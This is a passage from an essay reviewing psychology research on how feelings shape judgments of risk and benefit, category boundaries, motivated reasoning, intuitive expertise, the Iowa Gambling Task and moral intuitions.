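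The most useful results compare different students' ratings of the same thing. A negative correlation means that students who thought it riskier also tended to think it less beneficial:

| Item | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic drinks | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| Water fluoridation | −0.68 | −0.33 |
| Chemical plants | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Mobile phones | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Nuclear power plants | −0.30 | −0.07 |
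| Bicycles | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Average of all 23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items, though the difference was statistically significant for only five. The groups were small, and the hurried students answered only about a second faster per item, so the large difference for alcohol may not be typical.

Finucane and colleagues also averaged the risk and benefit ratings for each item and correlated the averages across items. The correlation was −0.80 under time pressure and −0.75 without it. Without cigarettes and solar power, which were extreme cases, the correlations were still −0.69 and −0.62. These correlations are weaker evidence for the heuristic, because solar power may really be both safer and more useful than cigarettes.

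### Changing one judgment through the other

In their second study, the researchers tested whether changing people's opinion of the risks also changed their opinion of the benefits, and vice versa. Just over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Depending on their group, they read only that the risks were high, the risks were low, the benefits were high or the benefits were low.

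For example, some students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, and that even the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. Their average rating of its risks fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits. Across the study's 12 combinations of technology and text, the changes in the two ratings, each divided by its standard error, had a correlation of −0.75.

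The effect was much less reliable in individual students. The rating that the text targeted moved in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the student's other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and stayed the same in 31%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second study with 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. The correlations across the 12 combinations were −0.87 and −0.84. The average changes in the rating that people hadn't read about were less uniform:

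| What people read | Other rating | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefits | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefits | Rise | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risks | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risks | Rise | −0.14 |

The results supported three of the four predictions. In the fourth case, people who read that the benefits were low lowered their ratings of the benefits but didn't come to think the technology was riskier. The only two exceptions in the original study also involved low benefits. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such information may not stir much feeling. For example, one text explained that natural gas can't run a refrigerator, which is unlikely to make anyone dislike it. They also suggest people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous.

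Neither team showed that feelings caused the changes. In *Risk as affect*, van Schaik, Renaud and colleagues consider it a major shortcoming that research on the affect heuristic hadn't measured affect. Some studies come closer to doing so. Finucane and colleagues describe Alhakami and Slovic's earlier finding that people who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high. King (2011) often found the same pattern for new consumer products, with a bigger gap between the two ratings when people had stronger feelings about a product. But people may like a product because they already think it safe and useful. Efendic and colleagues also mention research by Raue and others that didn't find the pattern.

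### Did people answer a different question?

Byrnes trusts these results but doubts how they have been interpreted. In everyday conversation, someone who says that Israel is the freest country in the Middle East usually also means that we should like Israel. He argues that people are so used to this that they look for an implied question about good and bad in many factual questions. When a survey asks how beneficial food preservatives are, some people may hear "Are food preservatives good, all things considered?" To the extent that this happened, he says, the affect heuristic is a miscommunication.

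Finucane and colleagues had considered a similar possibility, that people might carefully subtract the risks from the benefits and report the result on both scales. They thought time pressure would make this harder, so the stronger correlations under time pressure counted against it. But people don't need to subtract anything to hear "beneficial" as "good", and they may well hear it that way more often when they are in a hurry. The first study therefore can't rule out Byrnes's explanation.

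His explanation also covers the students who read that nuclear power was safe. If they take "beneficial" to mean "good on balance", they should raise their rating when they read that it is safer than they thought. Their answer would be sensible, but to a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

The ratings of risk are harder to explain this way, because "risky" doesn't usually mean "bad on balance", whereas "beneficial" can easily mean "good on balance". If people misunderstood only the word "beneficial", reading about high benefits shouldn't have lowered their ratings of risk, but it lowered them by 0.62. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may also hear "risky" as "bad". In that case, reading about low benefits should have raised their ratings of risk, but it didn't. The affect heuristic also has trouble explaining this result, so neither explanation is complete.

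More precise questions would help. After people read about nuclear power's safety record, researchers could offer them a prize for accurately estimating what percentage of the country's electricity nuclear power supplies. People would be unlikely to mistake this for a question about whether nuclear power is good. If those who had read that it was safe still gave higher estimates, their feelings would probably have affected their beliefs.

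### When an overall impression is good evidence

The halo effect is the tendency to judge a person's particular traits by an overall impression of that person. Byrnes extends the term to companies and ideas, and to bad impressions as well as good ones, which makes it equivalent to the affect heuristic. He expects, for example, that someone who likes Amazon will think it less likely to be breaking competition law than someone who dislikes it will.

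This can be reasonable, because good traits often do go together. A company that makes excellent exhaust silencers probably makes decent tyres. Suppose half of all car-parts companies are well run, and that 80% of products are good at a well-run company and 40% at a badly run one. The chance that a company's tyres are good is then 60%. If its silencers turn out to be good, the chance that it is well run rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the chance that its tyres are good rises to 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 40%, or about 67%. A buyer who learns that the silencers are good should therefore become slightly more confident in the tyres, but going to 95% would be relying far too much on the halo.

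Even the inverse relationship between judged risk and judged benefit could come from a sensible use of feelings. Suppose someone's liking for each technology accurately reflects its benefits minus its risks, but they remember nothing else about it. Suppose also that benefits and risks vary equally from one technology to another. If the person likes something 4 points more than average, it must have higher benefits than average, lower risks, or both. Their best guess is that its benefits are 2 points above average and its risks 2 points below. This is true even if actual risks and benefits tend to rise together, as long as the correlation isn't perfect. Across technologies, the person's guesses about risk and benefit would therefore be perfectly inversely correlated.

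So the opposed ratings in the first study don't prove that the students were reasoning badly. The second study is better evidence of a mistake, if people understood the questions. Learning that nuclear power is useful can reasonably make someone like it more, but liking it more gives them no new information about accidents. Someone who lowers their estimate of the risk because they like it more is counting its usefulness twice. If useful technologies tend to be riskier, as Finucane and colleagues think, that person should have raised the estimate instead.

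Byrnes adds that people's feelings are informative partly because of how they are learned. If murderers tended to wear purple shirts, people would come to dislike purple shirts. They would then notice that two things they disliked often went together, but only because that connection had made them dislike the shirts. Accidental connections can produce dislikes too. For example, a dislike of oysters that began with an unrelated stomach virus is no evidence that oysters are unsafe.

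### Valence as one dimension of a category

Feelings may also affect what people count as the same kind of thing. The brain's world-model receives the valence signal along with sights and sounds, and Byrnes argues in *Valence & Beliefs* that the world-model uses valence when it sorts things into categories. If each thing is a point in a space with a dimension for every feature, such as size, colour or smell, then things that lie close together form a category. Byrnes thinks valence is one of these dimensions, and often an important one.

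For some categories, liking or disliking a thing hardly affects whether people think it belongs. People can love sparrows and hate hummingbirds without doubting that both are birds. But they don't call something a pest or a roadblock unless they see it as bad. "Cult" is a less obvious case. Byrnes points out that checklists for identifying cults don't include "the group is bad", although people often use the word only for groups they dislike. He sees nothing wrong with this unless the speaker also insists that "cult" is a neutral description.

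His main example is someone who likes religion, dislikes Scientology and says that Scientology isn't really a religion. Suppose that, apart from valence, Scientology is 3 units from this person's idea of a typical religion, and that they count anything within 5 units as a religion. If they felt the same about both, the distance would be 3 and Scientology would count as a religion. If the valences differ by 6, the distance is √(3² + 6²), or about 6.7, so Scientology doesn't count. Someone who dislikes religion and Scientology equally should readily call Scientology a religion.

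Researchers could test this by measuring how people feel about religion and about Scientology, then asking them whether Scientology is a religion. If Byrnes is right, their answers should depend on how closely the two feelings match, and not only on how much they dislike Scientology. But a person might privately think of Scientology as a religion and deny it to avoid an awkward example in an argument. A better test would have people sort groups by similarity before anyone mentioned religion.

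Sorting by valence can be useful. A gardener who thinks of slugs, aphids and pigeons as pests knows to keep them all off the cabbages, though they have little else in common. Byrnes guesses that evolution favoured such categories because brains build world-models mainly to make better decisions. But these categories also make it harder for people to describe the world separately from how they feel about it. For example, "talented" is a term of praise, so if two people dislike Ahmed, the word will seem to fit him less well, even if they only want to know how well he dances ballet. They may notice this and correct for it, or even overcorrect, which is one reason Byrnes finds experiments on the halo effect hard to interpret.

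### Redrawing a concept to fit a feeling

Someone with a single strong feeling about a concept as broad as religion must either misjudge some of the things it covers or stop counting those things as religion. For example, a man who dislikes religion might turn down a choir because it sings Bach in a church, even though he would have enjoyed it. Or he might join and explain that singing Bach isn't really religious.

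If he joins, he makes a better choice about the choir, but he also protects his dislike of religion. Pleasant evenings in the church could have made religion a little more attractive to him, but they are less likely to if he thinks of them only as music. Once he has excluded every pleasant example, all the religion he knows will be unpleasant, but only because of how he uses the word.

People can also have good reasons to redraw a category. Biologists don't count whales as fish, for reasons that apply equally to animals they like and dislike. Someone who says that a group isn't a religion because it keeps its teachings secret can check their reasoning by asking whether they would also exclude a group they admire if it kept its teachings secret.

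In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes likes "capitalism" and his friend doesn't, yet they tend to agree on economic policy. This shows how far people can redraw a category. Suppose they both want bakeries to compete freely and oppose bailing out banks. Byrnes could treat the bakeries as typical capitalism and the bailout as a departure from it, while his friend could see the bailout as typical capitalism and the bakeries as ordinary small businesses. Each person's feeling about "capitalism" would then match their feelings about the things they put in that category.

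Redrawing the category has therefore spared them some bad judgments about policy, but they can now hardly use the word to communicate with each other. If one says that capitalism has made people richer and the other says that it has made them poorer, both may be right, because they mean different things by "capitalism". An outsider who knew only how they felt about capitalism would also make poor guesses about which policies they support.

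### Values in the way people divide their options

Categories can influence choices even if people feel nothing about them. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) imagines Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish home that kept meat and dairy separate. She no longer cares about the rule, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" This question may lead her to a different lunch than "Should I have something spicy?" would.

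Aronowitz argues that Masha still partly values her old way of life, and that this value lies in how she divides up her options rather than in her feelings or stated opinions. Aronowitz contrasts her with an artificial agent that has to find its way out of hedge mazes. A designer could choose the agent's rewards first and then work out the most useful way for it to represent a maze. That representation would only reflect the rewards, so we wouldn't need to count it as part of what the agent values. People's ways of dividing things up also come from other sources, including language and their own past. In one experiment, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark the start of a new event when someone in a video changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion.

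In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. He picks double panes over single because they are slightly safer for birds. He knows that visibly coated windows are much safer than either, but he doesn't think to sort windows by coating. If he does this sort of thing regularly, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds. He could resolve the conflict by changing how he thinks about windows or by caring less about birds.

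On Byrnes's account, Masha's thoughts about meat and dairy may no longer have any valence from her religion. Her world-model has just kept a category that her old feelings helped to form. This is simpler than saying that she still values the rule, and it explains her question equally well. Similarly, Hamza may just be bad at choosing windows. Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for people's past values in their present categories. Even if such a study confirmed that the old divisions last, it might not show that they are values.

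But she does identify something that concept valence leaves out. A concept can affect a decision by determining which options someone considers, before any of them seems good or bad. What Masha eats for lunch depends on the question she asks as well as on how she feels about the answers.

### Why people don't look for flaws in their own plans

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours the conclusion a person wants to reach. Byrnes explains it by the way valence keeps some searches going and stops others. He imagines someone who wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how:

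1. They keep the end of a plan in mind: "and then the coconut will be open".
2. Their brain tries out possible beginnings, such as hitting the coconut with a hammer, and checks whether each could plausibly lead to that end.
3. Each of these thoughts includes the open coconut, which attracts them, so even a thought about a poor method tends to have positive valence.
4. Since the brain keeps thoughts with positive valence, they go on searching until they find a plan that might work.

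Suppose someone has designed a gadget and tries to work out how it might fail. They have to keep "and then the gadget will fail" in mind, which is unpleasant because failure would be embarrassing and mean more work. Suppose also that the outcome and the effort of thinking each have half the weight in a thought, and that the effort has a valence of −2. If success has a valence of +6, a thought about how the gadget might succeed has a valence of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = +2. If failure has a valence of −6, a thought about how it might fail has a valence of −4. The designer will tend to drop thoughts about failure and find an excuse to do something else. The exact formula doesn't matter, as long as an unpleasant ending usually makes the whole thought less attractive.

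This can lead to overconfidence even if the designer judges each reason fairly. Suppose there are nine good reasons to expect success and nine to expect failure, and each doubles the odds of its conclusion. Together they cancel out, leaving even odds. If the designer finds all nine reasons for success but only one for failure, and forgets how unevenly they searched, they will put the odds of success at 256 to 1 (2⁸).

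People can also choose their evidence by choosing what to read. In Byrnes's example, someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can't simply decide to, but they can search for news about violent socialists, read the first fifty stories and avoid thinking about how they found them. Their world-model then learns from the stories in the normal way.

They may avoid opposing arguments for a similar reason. Most people have learned that seriously considering a good argument against one of their beliefs can make them doubt it. Doubt could confuse them, make them feel foolish or lead their friends to respect them less. Because they can foresee this, they dislike the argument before reading it. This can happen even to people who sincerely wish they were more open-minded.

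The bias should follow what someone wants at the time, which isn't always success. Byrnes mentions small children who act as if they can't do something easy after an adult tells them to do it without help. They want to fail because failing would show that the request was unreasonable. An adult who secretly hopes to get out of a trip might likewise find problems with the plan easily.

Byrnes also predicts less bias when mistakes quickly hurt the person who makes them. Few people fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong and so learn to check. Someone with mistaken political beliefs may never suffer for them. People can learn habits that counter the bias in other areas too, but they don't always learn them from ordinary life.

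### Other explanations for motivated reasoning

Byrnes supports this account with everyday examples rather than experiments. BeanFest provides some indirect evidence, since players who avoided good beans kept their mistaken beliefs about them. But avoiding a bean is different from refusing to think of an objection, and these players weren't trying to protect a belief they liked.

The experiments on risk and benefit suggest that selective searching isn't the only way feelings affect beliefs. The hurried students in Australia had little time to search, but their ratings of risk and benefit were more strongly opposed than those of students who had more time. In the second study and its replication, the researchers chose what people read. If these people understood the questions, their feelings affected their answers more directly.

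People may also overlook flaws in their own plans for a reason unrelated to valence. A designer has already fixed the problems they could think of, so the flaws that remain are the ones they are worst at noticing. Organisations sometimes ask a separate "red team" to attack a plan, and Byrnes thinks this works because the team wants the plan to fail. But outsiders might find more flaws just because they think differently from the designer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking outsiders to examine a design, promising some a bonus if it later fails and others a bonus if it succeeds. If Byrnes is right, the first group should find more flaws.

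Some evolutionary psychologists explain motivated reasoning as self-deception that helps people persuade others. A person who sincerely believes they deserve the biggest share of the food can argue for it more convincingly, so evolution may have favoured brains that form and protect self-serving beliefs. Byrnes thinks this is probably part of the explanation. But he argues that evolution didn't need to add a special mechanism for the bias, because almost any capable mind that can direct its thinking towards what it wants will be prone to it.

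The two theories are compatible. Evolution could have encouraged self-deception through valence, by making it unpleasant for people to think they are wrong. The theories differ most about beliefs that people have no reason to share. Suppose volunteers stood to win money if a certain claim turned out to be true, knew they couldn't affect the outcome, and never had to discuss it with anyone. Byrnes's theory predicts that they would still spend more time on evidence for the claim than on evidence against it. The persuasion theory predicts a much stronger bias in volunteers who expected to argue for the claim in front of an audience. An equally strong bias in both groups would favour Byrnes, though defenders of the persuasion theory could reply that people have rarely been able to rule out having to argue for a belief later.

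## When learned feelings can be trusted in unfamiliar situations

Feelings that distort someone's beliefs can still help them choose. A woman may overrate her brother's cooking because she likes him and still be right to call him in a crisis. Byrnes points out in *Valence & Normativity* that a brain needs such feelings to judge unfamiliar plans, but this doesn't show that the feelings will be right about them.

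### The argument for trust

The case for relying on a learned feeling in a new situation goes roughly like this:

1. The feeling sums up how many earlier cases turned out.
2. The new case resembles the earlier ones in the respects that made them turn out well or badly.
3. So the feeling is more likely than chance to be right about the new case.

The temporal-difference rule gives some support to the first premise, because it lets a single feeling reflect hundreds of outings that a person no longer remembers. Someone reasoning about those outings may have only three or four in mind. The premise is false for feelings that come from one unlucky experience or from hearsay, and avoidance can make such feelings last, as it did in BeanFest.

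The second premise can fail even when someone has had plenty of experience and a fair sample of it. Anna, for example, learned to swim in lakes, where rough water meant wind, cold and tired arms, and flat water meant an easy swim. She came to like the look of flat water. On holiday, she stands on an ocean beach and sees an inviting smooth gap between breaking waves. Such a gap is often a rip current, a narrow stream of water running out to sea. On the lakes, the lack of wind made the water both flat and safe, but here the water is flat because waves break less over the deeper channel where the current runs. Anna's feeling accurately reflects her past swimming, but it would lead her into the most dangerous water she can see.

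She gets no warning, because flat water looks familiar. A lake in a foreign country, surrounded by strange trees, might seem newer to her, but her feeling would still be reliable there. A learned feeling can be trusted if the old connection between the feature and the outcome still holds, and people can't tell whether it does from how new a place seems.

The argument can still be right about new cases on average. Suppose Anna's feeling picks the safer of two places to swim 90% of the time where the old connection holds, but only 20% of the time where it doesn't. If the connection holds at a share s of the places she visits, she will be right in 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) of cases, which is better than a coin toss if s is above 3/7, or about 43%. But at any particular beach, her chance of being right is either 90% or 20%, and she needs to know which. She should also consider how bad a mistake could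 be, because one mistake in a rip current could do her far more harm than many pleasant swims would do her good.

### When intuition becomes skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professionals can trust their intuitions. Kahneman was known for experiments in which people's intuitions failed, and Klein for studies of experts whose intuitions succeeded. They had expected to disagree about a lot, but found that they mostly agreed.

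Klein had studied commanders of fire crews, who usually considered only one plan. They imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it only if they foresaw a problem. Other researchers studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but when the researchers asked them about particular babies, the researchers found a range of signs, some of which hadn't yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had learned on an adult ward would presumably have had the wrong feelings about them.

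Kahneman gives the example of his own work assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as able to judge the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein explain the difference with two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, whether or not anyone can name them. The person must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building very likely gives some sign before it collapses. Public information is unlikely to show that a share is about to rise, because if it did, the price would already have risen. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good players lose many hands, but they get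 better at finding favourable bets with practice.

A 1992 review by James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. So a person can have skilled intuitions about some questions in their profession and unskilled ones about others.

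In some environments, feedback reinforces mistaken intuitions. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Dislikes can be self-fulfilling in a similar way. Someone who expects the people in a new office to be unfriendly may treat them coldly, which will probably make them unfriendly.

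Feelings about some concepts meet the two conditions much better than feelings about others. A parent who likes zoos finds out the same afternoon whether a visit was a good idea, and can go again next month. Someone who likes the idea of emigrating may do it once, take several years to learn how it has gone, and never find out how staying would have gone. Feelings about capitalism get hardly any clear feedback.

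Events can show that a nurse or a fire commander judged a situation wrongly, but it is less clear what could show that someone was wrong to feel that something was worth doing. The closest test is probably whether the person still endorses the choice after seeing its results and thinking about it. But the same feelings can affect that later judgment, so a person may never regret a poor choice.

The conditions also don't determine how far a skill extends. According to Kahneman and Klein, a chess master never meets a new kind of challenge, but people in most fields do. They give the example of a crew fighting a fire in a skyscraper whose supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. The crew may have excellent intuitions about other fires, but they have had no chance to learn about this one.

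Experts can sometimes tell when this has happened. Some physicians notice that a patient doesn't fit any familiar pattern and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein regard this as part of real expertise, and say that people without the skill don't recognize the limits of their knowledge. Confidence is a poor guide because it often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. Anna might be completely confident at the beach because calm water, a warm day and a clear sky all fit her idea of a safe swim. She could better judge whether to trust that feeling by asking where she learned it.

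### Four decks of cards

A famous experiment with playing cards seemed to show that feelings people can't explain can lead them to good choices before they know anything about the options. If this were true, it might be a reason to follow a hunch in an unfamiliar situation.

The experiment used the Iowa Gambling Task, which Damasio and other researchers developed to study patients with prefrontal damage. A player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. In A and B, the penalties come to $1,250 for every ten cards, so a player loses $250 for every ten cards drawn from those decks. In C and D, the penalties come to $250 for every ten cards, so the player gains $250. Nobody tells the players this, or that the game will end after 100 cards.

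Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, periodically paused the game to ask players what they knew and felt about it. They also measured how well the players' skin conducted electricity, a sign of arousal. On average, healthy players had a hunch about which decks were bad by about card 50 and could explain why by about card 80. But before they had even a hunch, they reportedly began to choose the good decks more often and to show more arousal just before choosing from a bad one. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex never showed this anticipatory arousal. They kept choosing bad decks, even though some of them had worked out which decks were bad. The researchers concluded that unconscious feelings guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without those feelings.

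Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such open questions had missed much of what players knew. A player might not mention an idea that still seemed tentative, for instance. They gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 more specific ones, starting after 20 cards and repeating them every ten. These students rated each deck, estimated what it would win or lose on average, and said which they would choose if they had to stay with one. They also estimated how much each deck usually paid, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and how large the average loss was. From these three answers, the researchers worked out what each student should expect from a deck:

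expected result per card = usual payment − (losing cards in ten ÷ 10) × average loss

A student who said that every card in a deck paid $100, and that one in ten also cost $1,250, should expect to lose an average of $25 a card.

Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as a good choice, judging each one by the results the student had seen so far. The cards come in a fixed order, and decks A and B are ahead early in the game. A student who picks them then is following the evidence, so this should hardly count as a mistake.

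At every interruption, even after only 20 cards, most of the students who were asked specific questions could identify one of the two best decks. They were more reliable at identifying these decks than at choosing them. Nearly all those who chose well could give estimates that justified their choice. This removes the main reason for thinking unconscious feelings were guiding them. It doesn't prove that conscious knowledge guided their choices, since a student could know which deck was best and still pick it because it felt right.

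The specific questions might have led students to work out things they wouldn't otherwise have noticed, but students who got them didn't perform significantly better than those who got the original questions. Persaud and colleagues later found that specific questions made people aware of the good decks earlier but didn't make them prefer those decks any earlier. This suggests that choices don't simply follow what people can report.

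Maia and McClelland hadn't measured arousal, so Fernie and Tunney repeated their experiment with 32 people and recorded skin conductance (*Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, 2013). Most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before then, their arousal in the five seconds before a choice didn't differ between good and bad decks. Only the players who showed knowledge reacted more strongly after losses from the bad decks. Fernie and Tunney also note that the difference in anticipatory arousal in the 1997 experiment was not statistically significant.

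Other results support a separate role for feelings. Fernie and Tunney describe a study by Guillaume and colleagues in which players did better if their arousal differed more between the decks, and if they had more accurate knowledge. These two advantages were uncorrelated, so each may have helped separately. However, the researchers tested players' knowledge only after the game. Turnbull and Evans found that patients with amnesia can learn to choose well, which they probably don't do entirely by remembering and comparing past results.

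Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied to Maia and McClelland in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), saying that their theory had never depended on feelings coming before knowledge. They claimed that feelings help people act well whether or not they know what they are doing. They therefore gave more weight to the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Maia and McClelland had suggested that such patients have trouble reversing a learned preference, so they might learn to like decks A and B, which start out ahead, and then keep choosing them. Bechara and colleagues answered that the patients do leave a bad deck after a loss, but return to it sooner and more often than other people.

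The patients are good evidence for separating knowledge from evaluation, as Byrnes does, but they don't show that healthy people's feelings are reliable. Bechara and colleagues themselves say that patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people in certain tasks.

Even if the original interpretation were correct, it would give little support to hunches in unfamiliar situations. The game meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since the decks follow fixed rules and each card shows its result immediately. Good feelings about decks C and D after 50 cards would show how quickly people can learn in those conditions. If the experimenters secretly switched the decks, the player would prefer the wrong decks until they had lost some money. People who come to like decks A and B in the first few rounds are also misled, although their feelings match everything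 they have seen.

### Reacting badly to harmless violence

Anna's feeling failed because she didn't know that flat water was no longer a sign of safety. Someone who knows that a sign no longer holds may still have the old feeling. Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Simulating Murder* by asking people to pretend to hurt someone.

They recruited 108 people aged 18 to 35 and told some of them to perform five acts on a research assistant:

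- hit his shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg)
- smash his hand with a rock (it was a rubber hand)
- fire a heavy metal replica of a handgun in his face
- draw a rubber knife across his throat
- smack a realistic baby doll against a table

The experimenter said each time that the act was pretend and would harm nobody. The person then held the hammer, gun or other object for a minute and thought about what they were going to do. A second group watched somebody else do the same things. A third group made similar movements for harmless purposes, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife or banging a hand broom on the table to shake out the dust.

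The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which is how strongly the blood vessels resist the flow of blood. It rises when small vessels narrow, and researchers associate a rise with unpleasant kinds of stress. These are the average changes from each person's resting level:

| What people did | While thinking about it beforehand | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend violence | +75 | +47 |
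| Watched pretend violence | +34 | +10 |
| Made harmless movements | +29 | −28 |

The people who performed the violence reacted significantly more than either of the other groups. This difference appeared before the first act, when they averaged about 90 and both other groups averaged about 30. But when people rated their own feelings afterwards, those who had performed the violence reported feeling no worse than those who had watched it. Both groups reported feeling worse than the people who had made harmless movements.

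The sizes of these effects may be unreliable. The researchers excluded 33 people from the physical measurements because of faulty equipment, mistakes or impossible readings, and individuals within each group varied widely. The difference between performing and watching only just met the usual standard for statistical significance.

Cushman and colleagues conclude that people are averse to the action itself as well as to its outcome. They borrow an explanation from the psychologist James Blair. A child who hits someone sees them cry, which is unpleasant. If this happens often enough, hitting becomes unpleasant in its own right. The temporal-difference rule predicts the same. If the feeling is attached to the movement, knowing that nobody will cry this time may not remove it.

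A rival explanation is that people couldn't help imagining a real shooting and reacted to the imagined victim. Cushman and colleagues reply that people who watched could imagine the victim too, so they should have reacted just as strongly. This is reasonable, but holding a gun may make the scene easier to imagine than watching somebody else hold one.

Performing the acts was also more socially awkward than watching them. A researcher asked volunteers to point a gun at a stranger's face, and they might have worried about how this looked or what their willingness to do it implied about them. On Byrnes's account, such thoughts have their own valence, which could be negative even if the volunteers didn't dislike the movement itself. Cutting a cardboard loaf controls for physical effort but not for embarrassment. Researchers could test for this by asking volunteers to do something equally embarrassing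 but harmless to a stranger, such as singing in his face, and measuring whether their blood vessels narrowed as much.

Only one person refused to perform any of the acts. In Byrnes's terms, the others' aversion contributed to the valence of the thought, but something else outweighed it, perhaps the idea of helping with research.

In a separate study, the researchers also looked for a link with moral judgment. They measured the resistance in people's blood vessels during a task of counting backwards in sevens, then asked them how acceptable it would be to push someone off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest. People whose resistance rose more during the arithmetic found it less acceptable. The correlation was −0.31 among 51 people, so it explained about 10% of the variation in their ratings, and it disappeared when people had to answer just yes or no. Since the task was arithmetic, the correlation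 may reflect how easily someone gets stressed rather than how they feel about violence.

After the pretend violence experiment, people with stronger reactions were again less willing to approve of harming one person to save many. The correlation was strongest among those who had only watched. If an aversion to the action were responsible, one might expect it to be strongest among those who had acted. But each group had only about 25 people, too few to tell whether the correlations really differed.

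If Cushman and colleagues are right about what the feeling attaches to, it can mislead people in both directions. People react badly to hitting a plastic doll, which harms nobody. But signing an order for torture or pressing a button that releases a bomb involves movements that people make every day for innocent reasons, so someone may know exactly what will happen and still feel much less than if they had to hurt the victim by hand.

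### Do moral feelings extend to new problems?

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene draws a general conclusion from cases like these in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings for common situations and a manual mode for unusual ones. His argument is roughly this:

1. Automatic responses become reliable through trial and error, whether in evolution, in the history of a culture or in one person's life.
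2. They can't be expected to work on problems for which no trial and error has prepared them.
3. Some moral problems are of this kind, including many that new technology creates.
4. So on those problems, people should rely less on automatic responses and more on deliberate reasoning.

To expect anything else, he says, would be to count on a "cognitive miracle".

The philosopher Peter Railton is more optimistic about intuition in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). He argues that the learning behind our feelings builds models of situations, as well as marking acts as good or bad. People can use these models to anticipate the drawbacks, benefits and risks of things they have never done, so an intuition about a new problem could be a sensible response to what is likely to happen.

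Greene and Railton have little reason to disagree that experience matters, but they could disagree about what counts as experience. The fire commanders Klein studied had probably imagined many more fires than they had fought. Talking and imagining can therefore prepare people for events they haven't been through, but only if what they imagine is accurate. If Anna imagined a hundred swims in the smooth gap, each going as it would on a lake, she would only become more confident in her mistaken belief.

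The main dispute is over the second premise, and rat experiments support both sides. The salt-starved rats adjusted to their new state without any practice, but the rats that were no longer thirsty had to try the drink in that state before they adjusted. If Byrnes is right that the important difference is how soon the outcome comes, we have less reason to trust moral intuitions about distant consequences, such as the effect of a pension law on people who are now children.

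It is also hard to say which moral problems are unfamiliar. Every problem is new in some respects, and a person can understand a new plan by combining familiar parts. Suppose someone can tap their phone to pay for malaria treatment that would save the life of a child they don't know. Saving a child's life is a familiar idea with a strong feeling attached to it, but tapping a phone has never felt like saving anyone. Greene would probably call the problem unfamiliar, and Railton could say that anyone who pictures the child clearly will have a feeling they can trust. To avoid circular reasoning, Greene needs a way to identify unfamiliar problems that doesn't depend on people's intuitions about them being bad. Kahneman and Klein's conditions could help, because we can ask what feedback people have had about similar choices before we ask whether their intuitions are right.

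Greene replied to Railton in *The Rat-a-gorical Imperative* (2017). He accepted that sophisticated learning may produce our intuitions, but argued that such learning still needs representative data and good training, and that a moral intuition may have had neither. For example, a boy whose friends laugh whenever he torments a dog gets quick and clear feedback, and he may build an excellent model of what makes them laugh. The model may even hold for animals he has never met. But a better model of what will happen doesn't help if he has learned to value the wrong things, and on Railton's view, too, his feelings would then generalise badly. This seems to be Greene's best point, but it applies to familiar problems as well as unfamiliar ones, so it supports a wider doubt about moral feelings than the one he started with.

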